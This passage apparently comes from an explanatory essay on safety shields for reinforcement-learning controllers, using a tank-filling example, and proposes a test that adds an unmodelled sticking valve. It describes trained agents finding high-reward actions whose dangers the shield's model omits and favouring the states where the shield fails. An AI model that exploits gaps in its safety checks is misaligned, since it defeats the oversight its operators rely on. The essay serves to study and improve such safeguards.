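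Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more hopefully, that an AI system able to seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate models of the world. Even if they are right, this may not help a particular shield. The agent's knowledge could be stored in the weights of a neural network while the shield relies on a model that engineers wrote years earlier. The more the agent has learned beyond that model, the better it can find high-reward actions whose dangers the model omits.

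Some influences stay small until a controller amplifies them. The safety filter of Seiler and colleagues began to oscillate near an obstacle because its model omitted a delay, and the tank's booster pump exceeded its measured range only after several quick fillings. An environment can also change over months in response to an agent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which would invalidate a safety record from earlier years. They advise developers of powerful AI to assume that such shifts will occur.

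An agent can also learn to avoid a gap in the model if the gap causes failures often enough and each failure reduces its reward. If a valve closes 50 times a day and sticks one time in ten, it sticks about five times a day, and the agent will probably learn to stop filling at a lower level. If the valve sticks once in 10,000 closings, it sticks about once in 200 days, which is too rare for the agent to learn from. The shield also removes some of the experience from which the agent would learn caution, because an agent that has never overflowed the tank has no reason to keep a margin.

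In experiments by Carr and colleagues, agents that suddenly lost their shield had far more violations than agents whose shield was withdrawn gradually, but fewer than agents that had never had one. Training with a shield therefore seems to teach an agent some safe habits, though far fewer than it learns when the shield is withdrawn gradually. When the model omits a dependency, however, the shield fails only in certain states, and those may be the ones the agent prefers.

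A more direct test would add one influence to the simulator and leave it out of the shield model. For the tank, this could be a valve that sticks one time in a hundred when it closes. Engineers could then count how often the sticking valve causes an overflow under a trained agent, an untrained one and the old controller. If the trained agent overflows the tank most often, the tests with the old controller understate the risk, and the engineers need to repeat those tests with the trained agent operating the valve.
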